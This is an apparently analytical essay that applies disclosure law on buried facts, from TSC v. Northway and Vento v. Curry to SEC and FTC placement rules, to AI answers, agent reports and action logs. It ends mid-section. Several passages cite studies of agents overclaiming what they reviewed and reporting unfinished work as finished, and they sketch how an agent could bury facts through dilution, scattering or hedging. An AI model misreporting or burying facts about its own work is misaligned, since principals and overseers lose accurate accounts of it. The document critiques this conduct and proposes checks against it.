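# Applying legal duties against burying facts to AI answers, reports and action logs

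## How a true statement can be buried, and what a duty against it would cover

A duty of disclosure is a legal obligation to tell someone a fact they need for a decision. Companies owe this duty to their shareholders, banks to their customers, and the two sides in a lawsuit to each other. Most disclosure law concerns whether a fact was disclosed at all. A smaller part concerns burying, which means stating a true and important fact in a place, form or volume of text that makes readers likely to miss it or its significance.

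Courts and regulators developed these rules for documents written by people. AI systems now produce three kinds of text that raise the same problem. One is an answer to a question, usually a few paragraphs from a chatbot or search engine. The other two come from agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions, such as opening files or running commands. When an agent finishes, it sends its principal (the person or organization it acts for) a final report on what it did and found. While the agent works, the surrounding software records each step in an action log. The model does not write the log, so the log can contain things the final report leaves out, but it may run to thousands of entries that nobody has organized for a reader.

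### Which facts count

A duty against burying needs a test for which facts it protects, since every long document puts most of its contents somewhere inconspicuous. American securities law has such a test, from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC from its founder's family and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then approved a sale of all TSC's assets to National. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document that asks for their votes. Northway, a shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement left out facts about National's control over TSC and about how good the terms were.

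The appeals court had counted as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too loose. For a fact left out of a proxy statement to be material, it required "a substantial likelihood" that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder's choice of vote. Northway had to show that the fact would have carried real weight in the shareholder's deliberations or, as the Court also put it, would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, but not that it would have changed anyone's vote. Generalized beyond shareholder votes, the test counts a fact as material if a reasonable reader would probably consider it important to the decision at hand. The reasonable reader here is an ordinary member of the intended audience, since a perfect reader could extract everything from any document and would need no protection.

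Under this test, whether a fact is material depends on what else the reader knows. The proxy statement prominently disclosed National's 34% stake in TSC and its five nominees on TSC's board, but not that one National executive chaired the board and another chaired its executive committee. Given what shareholders could already see, the Court declined to find the missing titles so obviously important that a judge could rule on them without a trial. It added that the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law if it had left out the stake and the five nominees.

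The Court rejected "might" because it worried that if the threshold were too low, managers who feared liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", and shareholders would make worse decisions. So a duty to mention everything of conceivable interest can itself cause important facts to be buried.

Regulators still use the warning about avalanches of trivial facts. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Chair Paul Atkins repeated it in January 2026 in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, which announced a review of the SEC's main list of what companies must disclose. In July, in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, he told companies they must "own responsibility for the volume, clarity, and substance" of their filings. In November, the SEC proposed in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*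 (2026) to trim the rules on executive pay while keeping what is material. Atkins wants lighter regulation, and a complaint about length is a convenient argument for it. He also limits materiality to financial returns, which the wording of the 1976 test does not do. The warning is sound, but it doesn't settle which facts are trivial.

A buried fact is disclosed but obscured, which distinguishes burying from silence and from half-truths. Silence is often lawful. Langevoort (2025), writing on the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, describes a presumption in favor of non-disclosure. The presumption gives way when someone tells a half-truth, a statement that misleads because it omits a material fact. A writer who buries a fact has included it and can point to the page, but American courts have not accepted this as a complete defense. In *McMahan & Co. v. Wherehouse Entertainment* (1990), a federal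 appeals court held that disclosure is judged "not by literal truth" but by whether it accurately informs buyers. Under the buried facts doctrine, as Inquirer Business' *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015) summarizes it, a disclosure that obscures its own content is insufficient.

### The acquisition example

The following case is invented. A buyer is thinking of acquiring a company and asks an agent to assess it. The agent takes 1,400 logged actions and delivers a 60-page report with a 300-word closing message. Three facts matter:

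- The agent never opened 12 of the company's 90 contracts.
- The revenue forecast depends on a contract that may end in March.
- The agent overwrote a shared spreadsheet.

All three facts are material, but to different decisions. The unopened contracts and the March date affect whether to buy and at what price. The spreadsheet may not affect the price, but somebody has to decide whether to restore it. That person may be an overseer, who is responsible for checking the agent's work and isn't necessarily the person who set the task. The *TSC* test concerned a single decision, the shareholders' vote, whereas an agent's final report may inform several, and the agent may know nothing about some of the people who read it.

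The example is plausible. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) documents agents that reported unfinished work as finished.

The closing message has room for all three facts, which take fewer than thirty words to state, a tenth of its length. Yet the agent could record them all truthfully and still leave the buyer unaware of them. It could put the count of unopened contracts in a note on method near the end, give the forecast on one page and the March date in a table many pages later, and mention the overwriting only in a line of the log.

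### Dilution and scattering

That version of the report buries facts in two ways. It surrounds a fact with so much other text that readers miss it (dilution), and it separates facts that make sense only together (scattering). Simple arithmetic shows that the two behave differently.

Suppose the buyer opens 6 of the 60 pages at random. The chance of seeing a fact on one particular page is 6/60, or 10%. If the fact means little without a second page, as the forecast means little without the March date, the buyer needs to open both. If one pick is the first page, five picks remain among the other 59 pages, so the chance of seeing both is 6/60 × 5/59, or about 0.85%.

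If the agent now pads the report to 120 pages without adding anything false, the chance of seeing the single fact drops to 5%, and the chance of seeing the pair drops to 6/120 × 5/119, or about 0.21%. Doubling the length halves the first chance and cuts the second to about a quarter of what it was. If the reader opens *k* pages of an *n*-page report, the chances are *k*/*n* and *k*(*k* − 1)/[*n*(*n* − 1)].

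Putting the two halves on one page of the 60-page report would raise the buyer's chance of seeing both from 0.85% back to 10%, without adding any words. If they stay on separate pages, the buyer would have to open 43 of the 60 pages to have an even chance of seeing both.

Real documents have both faults. Persson's *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (2017) quotes an analysis of checking accounts at ten large American banks. The median disclosure statement was 111 pages long, and no bank put the key fee information on a single page.

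The proxy statement in *TSC* was a milder example of scattering. It described a "substantial premium over current market values" for TSC's shareholders but gave the market prices needed to calculate that premium four pages later. At those prices, the premium was 27% on the preferred stock and 22% on the common. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The statement did not disclose that the investment bank that had called the deal fair valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, well below their $5.25 market price. The appeals court calculated that the lower value reduced the premiums to 12% and 2%. The Supreme Court left for trial whether the statement would have led shareholders to miscalculate the premium. But it refused to assume that they would read only the "bottom line" of the bank's opinion, so its reasonable reader is fairly diligent.

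People start reading at the top, not at a random page. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze and mouse movements of 59 paid online workers as they read chatbot answers. On average, the early part of an answer got more attention than the rest, and with longer answers readers spent a larger share of their time there. Some barely read the answer at all. The researchers had already dropped 24 workers after checking how much text they had viewed and how well they could summarize it, so the public may well read less carefully. The study used single answers on a screen, and people might read a 60-page report differently. But earlier eye-tracking work, summarized in *Not Always Top-Left* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that people often scan in F- or Z-shaped patterns and skip or revisit passages according to relevance.

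A fact in the opening lines of the closing message therefore has a much better chance than 10% of being seen, and a fact deep in an appendix probably has a worse one. The calculation also leaves out headings and search, which help a reader who knows what to look for, though a buyer who has never heard of the March date has no reason to search for it. It leaves out repetition too, since a fact that appears on three of the 60 pages has about a 27% chance of being seen. Finally, it assumes that a reader who sees a sentence understands what it means for the price.

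Random reading is a fair description of one situation, which Persson's formal model of a seller and a buyer explains. The buyer will purchase unless bad news turns up, can study only two aspects of the product, and cannot tell beforehand which aspects matter. The law forces the seller to mention the one unfavorable aspect. The seller complies but adds irrelevant items, adding more when they are easier to send. At some point sorting the items is no longer worth the buyer's effort, so the buyer studies items at random. The buyer then ends up no better informed than if the law did not exist.

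Persson's seller wants to hide something and can send unlimited trivia to do it. An agent that writes 60 pages where 10 would do may have no such motive, but the buyer's odds of finding the important fact are the same either way. That is a reason to apply the duty by looking at the text and its likely reader before asking about intent.

### Where a fact stands, and how records arrive

Persson concludes that disclosure law may have to regulate format as well as content. Such rules are placement duties, which are legal duties about where and how visibly a fact must appear in a document. They can require prominence, which a writer achieves through position, size, wording and repetition. They can also require proximity, which means placing a qualification close to the claim it qualifies. In the acquisition example, a prominence rule would require the closing message to mention the 12 unopened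 contracts, and a proximity rule would require the March date to appear next to the forecast.

Persson's model also shows a weakness in placement duties. A seller who must explain a product clearly can make the product itself more complicated, as when a landlord splits one rent into separate charges for maintenance, parking and laundry. Each charge is clear, but the total is still hard to see. An agent could similarly split one serious doubt about the forecast into a dozen small caveats in its report, all visible but none alarming.

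An action log needs a different kind of rule, because nobody wrote it for a reader. One such rule is a production-organization duty, a legal duty to hand over records in a usable order or with labels that match what the other side asked for. The overwriting of the spreadsheet is one entry among 1,400. The 12 unopened contracts are harder to find, because an action that never happened leaves no entry. An overseer can find them only by comparing the list of 90 contracts with the files the agent opened, according to the log. A rule about prominence would not help, because there is no sentence about them to move to the front. An index that matched log entries to contracts would show which contracts had no entries.

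### Forms a requirement could take

A legislature could impose such duties by statute. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act already contains a placement rule, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. People must be told, in what the European Commission calls "a clear and distinguishable manner", that they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that they must be told at the first interaction or exposure at the latest. The rule concerns the nature of the system and its output, so it would not cover the contract that may end in March.

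Courts can create liability too, often by building on a statute. Before *TSC*, Congress had regulated the soliciting of shareholders' votes, the SEC had written a rule against misleading proxy statements, and the Supreme Court had held in 1964 that the statute implied a right for private parties to sue. In *TSC*, decided in 1976, the Court defined "material", the key term in those suits.

A customer can also write the requirement into a contract. The General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, drafted a clause for its AI contracts in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts reads that draft as requiring "truthful, trustworthy" outputs. The agency published a revised version in June, with a new title focused on safeguarding data. It was still a proposal in July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described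 it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Requiring truthfulness alone would not help the buyer in the acquisition example, because all 60 pages may be true. A more useful clause would require the supplier's agent to list in its closing message every file it did not open.

The company that develops a model can adopt its own rule and train the model to follow it. The rule can reach all the model's users at once, but the company can also rewrite it, and outsiders have few ways to enforce it.

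Finally, a requirement can take the form of a test score. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, for example, scores agents by comparing what they claim to have reviewed with what they opened. Nobody has to meet a score until customers or developers start choosing models by it. A score also rewards whatever the test can measure, and it is much easier to check whether a report mentions the 12 contracts than whether a buyer would have noticed them.

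## Investor documents: related facts together, main risks at the front

In December 2016, Consolidated Communications agreed to buy FairPoint, another American telecoms company, and to pay in newly issued shares. Nasdaq rules required Consolidated's own shareholders to approve such a large share issue. The bank Morgan Stanley was Consolidated's lead adviser, gave the only opinion that the deal was fair, and would earn $13 million if it closed. An affiliate of the bank had also agreed to provide part of the $935 million in loans that the merger required. The document for shareholders disclosed the $13 million fee but mentioned only "additional fees" for the loans, without giving an amount.

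A shareholder, Richard Vento, asked a Delaware judge to halt the vote until the company disclosed the amount. The directors answered that shareholders could already work it out:

1. On page 128 of the 248-page document, a table of accounting adjustments listed $14.025 million in financing commitment fees.
2. About 100 pages into a separate filing, made more than ten weeks earlier, a letter showed that the Morgan Stanley affiliate was providing 40% of the loans.
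3. 40% of $14.025 million is about $5.6 million.

Chancellor Andre Bouchard rejected this defense in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Richard Vento v. Robert J. Curry* (2017). He expected a company to set out its adviser's conflicts of interest "in plain English in one place", and wrote that shareholders should not have to go on a "scavenger hunt". Shareholders who found all the scattered facts would still have had to guess how much Morgan Stanley would earn from the financing, because a bank that lends 40% of the money does not necessarily get 40% of the fees. As lead adviser, Morgan Stanley might have negotiated more. Bouchard blocked the vote until five days after Consolidated had published the amount alongside the bank's other fees.

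Consolidated then disclosed $7 million in financing fees, according to Law360's *Financial Adviser Fee Disclosures After Vento V. Curry* (2017), and its shareholders overwhelmingly approved the deal without delay. The new figure was a quarter higher than the directors' sum, though the two may not measure the same thing, because Bouchard's order also covered fees for syndication (selling parts of a loan to other lenders). With the $7 million included, the bank stood to earn $20 million from the deal instead of $13 million. A shareholder deciding how far to trust the bank's opinion would probably want to know that, even if it changed nobody's vote.

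*Vento* is a narrow precedent. It was a preliminary decision, issued the day after the parties submitted the case, and Delaware courts already required companies to disclose bankers' pay in full because boards rely heavily on bankers' opinions. Bouchard did not hold that every pair of related facts must appear on the same page.

### How much a reader can be left to work out

Federal courts use a more general test, the buried facts doctrine. In *Werner v. Werner* (2001), a federal appeals court described two ways a company can fail to meet it. The company can hide a fact in a very long document (dilution), or disclose it in separate pieces, so that a reasonable shareholder does not realize how they fit together (scattering).

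Rosenn listed earlier cases in which courts had applied the doctrine. In one from 1971, a 200-page merger document printed an adviser's favorable opinion in bold on page 2 but disclosed only in appendices near the end that the adviser was not independent. In 1976, a court faulted a company for splitting its account of a lawsuit with its former president across three places. In a 1977 case, a prospectus promised "similar" voting rights at the start, but its next-to-last page showed that shareholders' rights would be heavily diluted. Length alone did not decide the 1971 and 1977 cases, in which the worrying fact was much harder to find than the reassuring statement.

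The plaintiffs in *Werner* itself, minority shareholders in a family-owned ladder company, argued that the company had buried a plan to award shares to its managers. They failed to show this. The company had described the plan in a letter to all shareholders and set out the terms together in a note to the accompanying annual report. Each of its next three annual reports gave further details in a single section.

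Another part of *Werner* is harder to reconcile with *Vento*. Under the share plan, if a manager wanted to sell shares, the company could buy them for only their gain in value since they were awarded. Before a buyout in 1997, the company told shareholders that it would remove this right, so managers would receive the full price. It did not disclose how much the change was worth to the managers. Rosenn held that the omission was immaterial because shareholders could calculate the figure from old annual reports.

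Suppose a manager received *n* shares worth *a* each, and they were worth *p* each at the buyout. With the right in place, the company could pay *n*(*p* − *a*). Without it, the manager would receive *np*, which is more by *na*, the value of the shares when the company awarded them. The company could have printed the total in one line, but a shareholder had to work it out from the plan's terms in the 1991 annual report and the share numbers and values in the 1993 and 1994 reports.

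Readers could work out an approximate answer from the pieces in *Werner* but could only guess from those in *Vento*. The law also differed, since *Werner* was a federal securities fraud suit and *Vento* concerned what directors owe their shareholders before a vote, when a correction causes a delay of a few days at most. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020) describes an even more lenient ruling, in which a court found no fault with a company that had not disclosed its adviser's stake in the acquirer, because the adviser had listed the stake in its own 319-page filing.

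For AI reports, *Vento* is a better model than the lenient rulings, which rest on the assumption that shareholders know there is something to look up or calculate. The buyer in the acquisition example doesn't know that the forecast and the March date belong together. An agent can also do the calculation with almost no effort, so it has little reason to leave it to the buyer. The main argument for leniency, from *TSC*, is that a duty to print every figure a reader could derive would bury readers in trivia. Limiting the duty to material facts addresses most of that concern.

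When a material fact changes what a claim means, the report must therefore state both in the same passage. If the agent can calculate the combined result, it must give that too. A customer could test this by giving one group of readers only the passage with the claim, and another group the whole report and plenty of time. Both groups answer the same question, such as how much revenue the buyer should expect. If their answers differ materially, the passage fails the test.

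Sometimes the agent cannot calculate a result. *Vento* allowed for this, according to *Assessing Financial Advisor Compensation Disclosure Following Vento v. Curry* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017). The article still advised companies to put financing fees beside the adviser's other fees. An agent that cannot estimate an effect should say so next to the claim.

### Main risks at the front, generic risks at the end

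Courts apply the buried facts doctrine after somebody complains, and they have to judge what a reasonable shareholder would have noticed. Item 105 of Regulation S-K is more mechanical. It requires companies to describe the material factors that make an investment in them risky. Since 2020, it has also regulated where some of those risks go:

- Under Item 105(b), a company whose risk section runs past 15 pages must put a bulleted or numbered summary of the principal risks, no longer than two pages, near the front of the document.
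- Under Item 105(a), risks that could apply to any company go at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

The SEC adopted these rules because risk sections had become long and generic. It cited research that the word count of risk sections grew by more than 50% between 2006 and 2014, while the rest of the annual report grew by about 10%. The same research suggested that companies had begun to list immaterial risks as the danger of lawsuits rose. In the 1990s, the SEC asked for comments on capping the length of risk sections, but it never adopted a cap. The summary was a compromise that let companies write at length but gave readers a guide.

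Commenters objected that investors might read only the summary and get an imprecise idea of the risks. The SEC replied that, in its staff's experience, summaries in other filings had not detracted from the fuller text. It also added the two-page limit to its original proposal, partly to prevent long summaries.

An equivalent rule for AI reports would require any report above a set length to open with a short numbered list of the findings most likely to change the reader's decision, and to put caveats that would fit any report at the end under their own heading. Length and position are easy to check. To decide whether a caveat is generic, a checker can replace the company's name with another and see whether the sentence is still true. "Forecasts are uncertain" is true of any company, so it goes at the end. A sentence about the contract that may end in March would be false of most companies,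 so it can stay at the front.

### Equal prominence for the standard figure

Two figures shown together can still mislead if one is in a bold headline and the other in small print. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K covers a common case, in which companies publish "adjusted" profits that leave out costs they consider unusual. The rule allows such figures in SEC filings if the company also gives the most directly comparable figure under standard accounting rules, with "equal or greater prominence", and shows how it got from one to the other.

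The SEC adopted the rule in 2003, after Congress ordered the agency in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to stop companies' own financial measures from misleading investors. According to SEC staff guidance, a company violates the rule if, for example, it puts its adjusted figure before the standard one, prints it in larger or bolder type, or calls it a record without describing the standard figure just as prominently.

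An agent can also invent flattering measures. If it checked all 78 contracts it opened, it could truthfully report that it had checked 100% of the contracts it opened, but the buyer needs to know that it checked 78 out of 90. An agent that gives a figure it has estimated or defined itself would have to show the standard figure at least as prominently.

This is harder to apply than Item 10(e), because no official rules define a reviewed contract the way accounting rules define net income. The buyer would have to choose the standard figures before the work starts, such as the number of contracts the company supplied and the last full year's audited revenue. A checker can then see whether those figures appear, come first and are in type of the same size.

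### The opening of the acquisition report

To show all these requirements at work, the acquisition example needs three more invented figures. The company's audited revenue last year was $40 million. The agent forecasts $46 million for next year, and $9 million of that depends on the contract that may end in March. A bad opening might read as follows:

> **Revenue should grow 15% to $46 million.** The contract review found no unusual terms. Forecasts are always uncertain, and the review may not have covered every document.

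Nothing in it is false. An opening that met the requirements would read more like this:

> 1. Revenue was $40 million last year, according to the audited accounts. The agent forecasts $46 million for next year, but $9 million of that depends on a contract that may end in March. Without the contract, the forecast is $37 million, which is less than last year.
> 2. The agent opened 78 of the company's 90 contracts and found no unusual terms in them. It did not open the other 12 (listed on page 3), which could contain terms that affect the price.
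> 3. The agent overwrote a shared spreadsheet. The spreadsheet's owner needs to decide whether to restore the earlier version.

This version takes about 100 words, a third of the closing message. The buyer no longer has to find the March date or subtract $9 million from $46 million to see that the forecast growth of 15% would become a fall of 7.5%. The general warning about forecasts has moved to the end of the report.

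The third item goes beyond Item 105, which covers only what makes an investment risky. A summary for investors could leave the third item out, but an overseer needs it.

The bad opening also describes something that has happened as something that might have. The agent knew it had not opened 12 contracts, but wrote that the review "may not" have covered everything. *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, 2021) describes an enforcement action over the same fault. An educational services company had warned investors that a data privacy incident "could" lead to a major breach, when it had already suffered one. The SEC called the warning misleading. A checker could compare every "may" or "could" about an agent's own work with the action log.

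### What companies put in their summaries

The summary rule took effect in November 2020. Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi examined the first annual reports that 439 S&P 500 companies filed under it. Most companies that wrote a summary copied all or most of the subheadings from the risk section into it, often word for word and in the same order. Only 21 put the risks in order of priority or listed fewer than half of them. More than 20 placed the summary somewhere other than the start of the risk section, sometimes inside the standard note about forward-looking statements.

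These companies averaged about 30 risks each. A summary with 30 subheadings can fit on two pages, but it gives the reader little idea which risks matter, so in effect it still dilutes the main ones. Limiting the number of items would work better than limiting the number of pages. *More is Better* (Deeken, 2022) proposes a separate summary document for ordinary investors that would name the company's top five risks.

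The most serious weakness of any summary rule is that the writer has to choose what to include. With a limit of five, a company that wants to hide a risk can fill the list with other real risks. An agent could also leave out a major risk by misjudging what matters to the buyer. In the acquisition example, it might list five small legal points and leave the March date on page 40.

One reply is that the reader can set the questions. Deeken's summary would partly do this. Each company would have to explain how it makes money, who its major customers are, who controls it and what large payments are coming due, but it would choose which five risks to include. A buyer could likewise require every agent to state, besides the list of unopened files, which files it changed and which assumption would most change the forecast if wrong.

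A checker can compare the answers about files with the action log, but checking the answer about the forecast takes someone who understands the business. Fixed questions therefore reduce the agent's freedom to choose but do not remove it. They also miss any problem that nobody thought to ask about.

The buried facts doctrine offers some protection here. If a report's summary is reassuring but its body contains bad news, the report resembles the 1977 prospectus that promised "similar" voting rights. A reviewer can look for such contradictions without knowing in advance which facts matter most, but has to read the whole report, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

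### Avoiding the length trigger

Requiring a summary only when the risk section exceeds 15 pages gives companies a reason to write shorter sections. Kingsley and colleagues found that in the first year, 32 companies cut their risk sections from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer, and only one of them included a summary. The SEC had predicted that companies might shorten their sections and regarded this as a possible benefit, since a shorter section is easier to read.

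An agent could avoid writing a summary by delivering the 60-page acquisition report as four 15-page files. None would be long enough to need one, but the buyer would have just as much to read. A company cannot do this so easily with its annual report, because its risk factors belong in a single section.

Counting all the text an agent delivers for one task would close this gap. Another solution is to drop the threshold and always require a summary. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, urged the SEC to require one from every company. The SEC kept the threshold to avoid imposing undue costs on companies with less complex risks. That reason is weak for an agent, which can write a summary in seconds.

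Saving the reader's time is a better reason for some threshold. A summary of a 150-word chatbot answer would just repeat it, so the only requirement for short answers could be to put the most important fact first.

### Why risk sections stayed long

Risk sections grew longer after the SEC's changes, which the agency had hoped might shorten them. Among the large companies in Kingsley and colleagues' study, the average rose from about 12 pages to about 13 in the first year. Kingsley and Jaconi (2026), in *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, found an average of about 14.3 pages across 427 companies in the fifth year. The average number of risks rose from 30.1 before the change to 32. The summaries and the pandemic account for some of the first year's growth. Neither study had a comparison group, so the sections might have grown even more without the rule.

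When Deeken, a partner at the law firm Akin Gump, began to practice in 1999, he heard of a company that people criticized for listing too many risks, about 35, in its prospectus. The nine recent prospectuses he checked for his article averaged 66. This is rough evidence, since the earlier figure comes from one remembered company. Prospectuses also differ from annual reports, in which large companies average only 32 risks, though that is still close to the number that once seemed excessive.

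The rule on generic risks has also had limited effect. In the fifth year, nearly a third of companies used the "General Risk Factors" heading, and they listed an average of about five risks under it. Kingsley and colleagues had noticed in the first year that some companies put risks such as natural disasters and the loss of key staff there, while others put the same risks under ordinary headings. Each company decides for itself what counts as generic. If agents decided which of their own caveats were generic, the results would probably be just as uneven, so someone else should do the name-swapping check.

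The page counts do not show that the summary rule failed, because a reader can see the main risk on the first page however many pages follow. On this view, the rule should be judged by how many readers notice that risk, which page counts do not measure. Deeken doubts that even a good summary helps inside a long prospectus, because the length puts ordinary investors off opening it, so he wants the summary to be a separate document. An agent's closing message is already separate from its report, so the summary should go in both.

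Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a speech from February 2026, doubted that the SEC's own rule had caused the length. He recalled that when the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what worried management most. He now describes the result as "written by lawyers for lawyers", and suggested two possible reforms:

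- The SEC or the company could publish a standard list of risks that apply to most companies, separately from the annual report. The report could then refer to the list and add only what is specific to the company.
- The SEC could create a safe harbor, a rule that shields companies from fraud claims for leaving out the effects of widely publicized events that are likely to affect most companies.

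The US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbor, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that when a risk is common to many companies, investors most need to know how exposed each one is and what it plans to do about it. Nasdaq wanted the rules to make clear that risk factors concern only the future. Such a rule might, depending on its wording, make it harder to hold a company responsible for describing a past breach as a possibility.

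The SEC had not formally proposed the two ideas when Corporate Compliance Insights discussed them later in 2026. Its November proposal on executive pay would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 105 or Item 10. A proposal from May could matter more. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that it would give most public companies the lighter disclosure duties that smaller ones now have. Smaller companies currently do not have to include risk factors in their annual reports. If the SEC extended that exemption too, the summary rule would cover far fewer annual reports.

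A standard list would suit AI reports well. A developer could publish its models' general limitations once, so its agents would not need to repeat in every report that forecasts are uncertain or that AI can make mistakes. Norges Bank Investment Management's point would still apply. The list can include a general warning that an agent may overlook documents, but the buyer also needs to know which 12 contracts this agent did not open.

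## Health warnings in Google's AI answers: how close a warning must stand to a claim

Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results of many searches, including searches about symptoms and treatments. In February 2026, the Guardian found that these summaries showed no health warning until a reader clicked a button labeled "Show more". The warning then appeared below all the extra text, in smaller and lighter type. It said that the answer was for information only, that readers should ask a professional for medical advice, and that AI can make mistakes. The Irish Examiner carried the story as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

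A Google spokesperson disputed none of this but replied that the text of the summaries often includes advice to seek medical attention "when appropriate". Advice inside an answer is harder to miss than a footer, but it appears only if the model detects that the reader needs it.

Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher who studies medical disclaimers, told the Guardian that a summary at the top of the page feels complete and reassures people, so they are less likely to click "Show more". If so, readers who trust the summary are especially likely to miss the warning behind that button. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the warning to come first, in type as large as the rest.

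A month earlier, Google had removed AI Overviews for certain searches about liver tests because the answers were wrong. Android Authority reported that slightly reworded searches still produced them. The changes reported since February concern other parts of the product. According to *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026), Google agreed in June to show its sources more clearly after a ruling by UK regulators. In October, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that some summaries on desktop had lost even the label "AI Overview", though phones still showed it. Schwartz suspected a bug.

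### The "clear and conspicuous" standard

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, says that a disclosure needed to keep an advertisement from misleading people must be "clear and conspicuous". Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define this as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, the disclosure must also be unavoidable. Older FTC staff guidance, *.com Disclosures* (2013), adds that it should be as close as possible to the claim it qualifies.

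Google's warning does worst on visibility. A disclosure's size, contrast and location should make it stand out from the surrounding text, but Google made the warning smaller and fainter than the answer.

The wording is better, because advice to consult a professional is easy to understand. But the FTC staff also want consumers to connect a disclosure with the particular claim it modifies, and a notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't show them which sentence to doubt.

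The staff prefer the claim and the disclosure to appear on the same screen. They warn that when a lot of unrelated material separates the two, even people who scroll down may not connect them. When a reader expands an AI Overview, all the newly revealed text appears between the first claim and the warning.

The standard's treatment of links fits this case most closely. In one example from the 2023 guides, an influencer's followers can see a paid endorsement but must click a link labeled "more" to learn about the payment. The FTC considers that disclosure avoidable and therefore inadequate. Google's "Show more" button likewise makes readers click to see the health warning. According to the 2013 guidance, disclosures about serious health and safety issues are also unlikely to work if people can reach them only through a link.

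These two documents are guidance, but the FTC has since put a similar test into a binding rule, the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, a disclosure fails the test if a consumer has to take any action to see it, such as clicking a link or hovering over an icon.

Google's best defense would be that a warning's position matters only because it affects whether people see the warning. The 2013 guidance treats whether the information actually reaches consumers as the ultimate test, and advises companies to monitor how many people click through to a disclosure. If nearly everyone clicked "Show more" and read to the end, the layout would matter less, but only Google can measure this. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues more generally that when AI health guidance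 causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

Under the same guidance, a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot make up for a false one. If a summary gives the wrong normal range for a liver test, a warning in large type at the top would not be enough. Google would have to correct the range or remove the summary, as it did for some searches in January.

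### Whether the standard reaches chatbot answers

The FTC does not appear to have applied this standard to the position of a warning in a chatbot's answer. Its guides and rule cover advertisements, endorsements and reviews, and a summary about liver tests is usually none of these. The FTC would have to rely on the general ban on deceptive practices and show that the answer misled reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. Its AI cases have mostly concerned what companies promise about their products. In 2024, for example, it accused DoNotPay of making false claims about its "robot lawyer".

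In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), a critical Techdirt article by Keith Fentonmiller, summarizes the argument. The FTC reasons that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible because companies market their AI as helpful, so a developer that steers answers toward some other goal without telling users is likely to deceive them.

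The FTC's proposal is aimed at state regulation. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports a warning to companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and elsewhere. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the legal risk comes from changes that developers do not disclose. The proposal would therefore make developers tell users how they shape answers, but it would not regulate where a caveat goes. It does treat the answer itself as something that can deceive a consumer, which the FTC would need to establish before it could apply its rules on placement.

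### Laws that fix where a notice goes

Some legislatures have already passed laws on where notices for AI output must appear. The table summarizes the main notice that each of four such laws required when it first took effect.

| Law | Who must give the notice | What it must convey | Where or when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 3030 (January 2025) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use AI to write to patients about their health | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a human | At the start of a letter or email; throughout an online chat |
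| California's SB 243 (January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship | That the chatbot is artificial and not human | When a reasonable person could take it for a human; at least every three hours for users known to be minors |
| New York's AI companion law (November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | That the user is not communicating with a human | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues |
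| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (August 2026) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | That the person is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | At the first interaction at the latest |

AB 3030 has the strictest rule on position, but it does not cover search engines. If Google's health summaries came from a hospital, a notice at the bottom of an expanded answer would break the rule. The law also exempts any message that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed.

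All four notices concern the nature of the system, which is the same for every answer, so a legislature can draft them in advance. But a patient cannot learn from them that a particular drug is dangerous with the one they already take. In the acquisition example, the agent could print "AI generated this report" at the top of all 60 pages without mentioning the contract that may end in March.

The two companion laws come closer to requiring a notice that depends on the conversation. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to crisis services. But the referral covers only one kind of danger, which the legislature chose beforehand.

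### Medical disclaimers in model answers

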